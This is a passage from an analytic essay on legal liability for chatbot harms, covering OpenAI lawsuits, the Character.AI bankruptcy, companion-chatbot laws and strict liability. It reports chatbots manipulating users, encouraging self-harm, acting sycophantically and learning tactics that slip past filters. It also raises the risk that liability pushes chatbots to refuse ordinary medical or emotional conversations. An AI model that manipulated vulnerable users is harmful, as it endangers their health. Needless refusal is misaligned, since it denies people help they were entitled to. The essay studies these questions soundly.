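OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the teenager's death. According to Thubron's *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT*, the company blames his "misuse" and "unforeseeable use" of the product, and says its terms forbid asking for advice about self-harm. It also argues that he had suicidal thoughts years before he used ChatGPT, and that he told the chatbot people had ignored his requests for help. The family's lawyer replied that he had used the chatbot "in the very way it was programmed to act".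 The wellness company would struggle to make the misuse argument, because its chatbot is meant for questions about health.

A California court has grouped *Raine* with 11 other cases against OpenAI. The decision was procedural and did not address whether the claims were sound. OpenAI maintains that ChatGPT is not a product. It repeated this argument in October 2026, when it asked a Florida court to dismiss three suits over a mass shooting (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*).

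The plaintiffs in these cases don't all allege the same state of mind. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) reports that four of eight suits described in one court filing rely on a California law against deliberately aiding or encouraging suicide. *Raine* is not one of the four. A complaint that Tech Justice Law (2025) published for Allan Brooks, who says ChatGPT drew him into delusions, describes the harm as both foreseeable and the result of "deliberate design choices". These claims are compatible because a company can deliberately choose a reward without wanting everything the reward produces.

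Liability can also depend on the kind of harm. Mondaq's defence lawyers cite a case in which a federal court dismissed claims that an online betting company had caused addiction, because New York law required a physical injury. If the wellness chatbot had encouraged the man to gamble away his savings instead of stopping his tablets, a similar claim in New York could fail for the same reason.

### When the company can't pay

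Even a successful claim is worth little if the company has no money. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. F-NEWS's *Character.AI ist insolvent*, citing Reuters, puts its losses at eight to nine million dollars a month, mostly from computing and staff costs, so the lawsuits were only part of its financial trouble. In January, the company and Google had agreed in principle to settle five families' cases, but those settlements were neither final nor paid when Character.AI filed.

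The families may now have to wait alongside Character.AI's other creditors, though the bankruptcy doesn't automatically end their claims against Google. Disney had offered $20 million to license some of Character.AI's technology. When it filed, Character.AI planned a court-supervised sale by the end of the year and said it would shut the platform down if it received no suitable bid, according to the Los Angeles Times.

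Lawsuits are a weaker deterrent for companies that might go bankrupt. A start-up that is already losing money may take risks that a richer company would avoid, because it can't lose more than it has. Rules that apply before anyone gets hurt don't depend on the company being able to pay afterwards.

### Rules for companion chatbots

California's companion-chatbot law, which took effect in January 2026, is one example. Operators must tell users they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise, and must have a procedure for responding to suicidal thoughts. If operators know a user is a minor, they must remind the user to take a break at least every three hours. People injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

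None of this requires proof of what the company wanted. But the law covers only the dangers that legislators thought of. A procedure for suicidal thoughts would probably not have helped a man who wanted to stop taking his heart tablets. An earlier version of the bill also targeted unpredictable rewards that keep people using a chatbot, but legislators removed that part.

China's internet regulator proposed broader rules for human-like AI services in December 2025. Some of the draft rules addressed purpose, barring companies from making emotional dependence or control over users' psychology a design goal. Others would apply whatever a company's aims, including bans on encouraging self-harm and emotionally manipulating users. Companion services would also have to offer an easy way to exit and could not obstruct users who wanted to leave. That rule would probably cover a chatbot that pleads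 with users to stay, even if the behavior came from romantic fiction in its training data.

### What developers promise

Developers also publish their own rules. Google DeepMind's safety framework sets a threshold for harmful manipulation. A model reaches it if it could systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, in a way that could reasonably cause additional harm on a severe scale. The framework treats this as a form of misuse, so the threshold fits deliberate manipulation best. The wellness chatbot could stay far below it, because encouraging someone to do what they already want to do takes little persuasive skill.

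Anthropic's constitution, which describes how Claude should behave, is about the influence itself. It rules out techniques that exploit psychological weaknesses or bypass people's reasoning, and it doesn't let operators turn Claude against users' basic interests. It also treats reluctance to disclose an attempt at influence as a warning sign, much like the objection test for trust. OpenAI's equivalent, the Model Spec, has told its models not to be sycophantic or steer users towards the models' own agenda. OpenAI reorganised it in October 2026 around five values, including honesty and human agency.

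The wellness chatbot would break both Anthropic's and OpenAI's rules, whether or not anyone intended its behaviour. But a written rule doesn't ensure that the trained model will follow it. OpenAI's guidance already opposed sycophancy when the company released its sycophantic update in April 2025. Published rules can still have legal consequences, because a regulator could argue that a company deceived consumers by promising behaviour it had never tested for.

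### Should companies be liable without intent?

The best argument for liability without intent is that requiring intent or knowledge rewards companies for not checking for manipulation. A team that picks new versions from a usage chart and never reads the conversations can truthfully say it knew of no manipulation. Users also can't see the training data or live test results, so they could rarely prove a bad motive even where there was one. There is a good case for making the company bear the cost, because it can test its chatbot before release and profits from the ratings or engagement that shaped it.

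Liability would also make better tests more valuable. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that if manipulative behaviour in testing predicts later harm, developers could use it as a warning before they release a model. A company that expected to pay for that harm would have more reason to find out whether its tests predict it.

However, companies might respond to liability by making chatbots worse. The legally safest chatbot might refuse to discuss medicine, loneliness or grief, and send everyone to professionals many of them can't afford. People don't sue over a helpful conversation they never had, so courts wouldn't see the harm caused by these refusals.

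Hindsight also complicates judgments of responsibility. After a death, a jury reads the one conversation that went wrong, and the warning signs look obvious, but the company may have handled millions of other conversations that week. In Sharma and colleagues' study of Claude, the most severe risk of distorting users' beliefs appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. Some of the people in those conversations were probably in trouble before they opened the app, and it is hard to know what they would have done without it.

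Liability can discourage testing if it depends on what the company knew. A developer that tests its chatbot and finds it encouraging harmful plans has created evidence against itself that it could have avoided by not testing. Strict liability removes this incentive because the company pays whether or not it knew about the risk, so it is better off preventing the harm. But a careful company must also pay when its precautions fail.

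Holding companies liable for foreseeable harm, and requiring them to show what precautions they took, would meet most of these objections. Companies could no longer benefit from ignorance, but they would have a defence if they had made a serious effort to prevent harm. It would be hard to decide what counts as a serious effort. Filtering out harmful conversations would not be enough on its own, since Williams and colleagues' chatbots learned tactics that the filter missed. A company that trains on ratings could reasonably be required to compare its chatbot before and after that training, using invented users with and without signs of vulnerability.

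The wellness company ran only standard tests, so under this rule it would probably be at fault. The man would still have to persuade a court that he would have kept taking his tablets if the chatbot had told him to call his doctor.
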